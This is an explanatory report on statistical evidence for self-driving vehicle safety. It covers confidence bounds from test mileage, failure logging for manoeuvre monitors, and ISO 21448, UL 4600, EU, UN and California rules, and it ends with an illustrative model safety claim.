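Salako and Muhammad illustrate their warning about coarse logs with a numerical example of a safety monitor that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when it shouldn't (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a missed hazard).

Before the monitor goes into use, the assessor is 90% confident that it fails in at most about one decision in 10 billion. It then makes about 900 billion correct decisions, followed by one failure. The assessor wants to restore 95% confidence in the bound that the monitor had supported before it failed. Under CBI, this takes about 10 billion more correct decisions if the log records only that a failure occurred, but about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many, if it records which kind of failure it was.

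Knowing whether a failure was a false alarm or a missed hazard can make the assessor more demanding. A good monitor might almost never raise a false alarm, with nearly all its rare failures being missed hazards. One false alarm would then be strong evidence that the monitor being tested isn't a good one. If the log omits the kind of failure, the same event could have been a missed hazard, which a good monitor does occasionally produce. The method then misses the worst interpretation of the event, which it is supposed to find.

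The 10 trillion figure also depends on a belief that neither kind of failure can be rarer than one in 10^15 decisions. An assessor who can justify a minimum failure rate only for the two kinds combined loses all confidence after one failure, and no amount of further success restores it. These figures are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad do not convert decisions into miles or crashes.

Their remedy is to do the calculation for every combination of failures consistent with the log and report the worst result. The same rule works when a log doesn't show the driving conditions. After one crash in 10 million miles split evenly between hard and easy conditions, the bound is 0.56 crashes per million miles if the crash happened in hard conditions and 0.85 if it happened in easy ones. A developer who doesn't know which can claim only 0.85.

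Recording the detail during testing takes much less work than reconstructing it later. Salako and Muhammad recommend tagging each decision with the software version and the driving conditions, and keeping the sensor data needed to judge it later. The rule for judging must not depend on the monitor's own score. They point to a large American government trial of connected cars, which recorded vehicle data ten times a second alongside video. Analysts then noted the road layout, manoeuvre, lighting and weather from the recordings. Testers can later split a stratum or replay a takeover only if they have records like these.

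### What standards and regulators ask for

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but the design isn't good enough, for example when the software misreads a scene. It comes closest to the calculations described here, and Betschinske and colleagues explain that it includes a worked example of the failure-free formula. The standard also requires tests to cover the relevant situations sufficiently, including hazards nobody has identified yet, so the developer must justify the choice of routes.

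It doesn't set a confidence level. The worked example uses about 63%, at which one million clean miles are enough to claim at most one failure per million miles, compared with 3 million at 95% and 4.6 million at 99%. (Betschinske and colleagues print 67%, but the 4.6-fold increase that they give for moving to 99% fits 63%.)

ISO 21448 also allows developers to choose test routes for their difficulty. Betschinske and colleagues looked for research that worked out how much driving this could save and found none. They suggest importance sampling as a possible basis but doubt that anyone could describe real routes well enough, since so many features of the road, weather and traffic might matter. The weighted rate and Bishop and Povyakalo's bound avoid part of this problem because they need only the share of each stratum and typical test miles within it.

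The review covers ten ways to reduce the distance a developer must drive, including simulation, tests of selected scenarios and better use of near misses. In the near-miss approach, analysts measure how close the vehicle comes to a collision and extrapolate to the point of contact. Some studies have matched real traffic statistics this way with far less driving, but the result depends heavily on the measure of closeness used. Every approach had gaps or serious weaknesses, and Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none can fully replace driving on real roads. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, but the same few problems recur across the approaches, especially doubts about whether simulated or selected situations represent ordinary driving.

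UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, focuses more on the argument for safety than on the amount of testing. Salako and Muhammad describe its 2022 edition as a structure for scrutinising the evidence behind safety claims. An assessor could use it to ask whether the test profile matches the operational profile.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the procedures and technical specifications for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The version in force dates from 24 March 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the latest amendment added rules for cars that park themselves and removed the limit on how many such cars a maker can have approved. Self-parking has a narrow ODD, so it is one of the easier cases for matching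 test miles to actual use.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared validation method. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for these systems. They consist of two parallel instruments because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. One is a global technical regulation. Its proposed version, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires a documented safety case, monitoring after vehicles go into service, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads.

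The other, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. Countries have six months from the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July 2026 to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, in late January 2027.

California's current rules, approved on 28 April 2026 according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), set minimum test distances. Mishra (2026) reports that makers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply for commercial service. Makers of heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 miles in each phase.

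These distances are too short to show that a vehicle is reliable. Even if a light vehicle drove all 100,000 miles without a crash, with driving conditions in exactly the proportions expected in use, the 95% upper bound on its crash rate would be 30 per million miles. That is about nine times the rate at which American drivers' vehicles are in police-reported crashes. Driving the minimum distance can reveal that a vehicle is plainly unready, but showing that it is safe requires other evidence.

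Where a company tests matters under California's rules. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that truck makers can count up to 400,000 test miles driven outside the state if the ODD there was comparable to California's and equivalent safety data support them. But a comparable ODD doesn't make the miles interchangeable, because the operational profiles can still differ. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026) reports that companies need a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation, and that each modification requires more test miles and more work on the safety case.

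California has expanded its reports on system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Outsiders could use these reports to compare conditions if companies broke down the miles and the events in the same way. But the DMV dropped a proposal that truck makers submit a list of every route in their ODD, after objections that the lists would be burdensome to maintain. It also asks manufacturers to describe how their evidence supports the safety case instead of submitting the evidence itself. Manufacturers choose and explain their own standards, because the DMV recognises no single overarching one.

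### A model claim

A developer could state a defensible claim in a paragraph like this one, which uses invented figures:

> The 95% upper confidence bound for driving software version 7.2 is 4.3 crashes per million miles on streets in City A with speed limits of up to 45 mph, by day and night, in dry weather and rain but not in snow or floods. A crash is any contact that causes injury or visible damage, regardless of fault. The fleet had 90 crashes in 3.6 million miles on wet roads and 6 in 6.4 million miles on dry roads. These counts include 28 wet and 2 dry crashes that replays predicted would have happened if safety drivers had not taken over. Based on ride logs and weather records for the past year, 10% of expected use is on wet roads and the rest on dry ones, which gives a weighted rate of 3.3 crashes per million miles. If the wet share were 12%, the bound would be 4.8. The developer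 filed the strata, their shares of expected use, the definition of a crash, the mileages and the stopping rule with an outside assessor before the test, made no earlier attempts, and did not change the software or sensors during it. The bound comes from the gamma method. It assumes that the test miles on each type of road were typical of customers' miles, that the mix of use and the behaviour of other road users will not change, that crashes are independent, that the fleet detected every crash, and that the replays are correct.

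Testers have to publish the results for wet and dry roads alongside the weighted rate, because few readers will have exactly the expected mix of driving. Someone who does 30% of their driving on wet roads can use those results to calculate a rate of 8.2 crashes per million miles, about two and a half times the published 3.3. A different vehicle that crashed 3.3 times per million miles on both wet and dry roads would have the same weighted rate but would be much safer for this driver.

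Regulators also need the separate results, because some, such as California's DMV, can restrict the weather in which a fleet operates. Banning this vehicle from wet roads would cut its estimated crash rate from 3.3 to 0.9 per million miles. Banning the other vehicle from wet roads would reduce its service without lowering its crash rate per mile.
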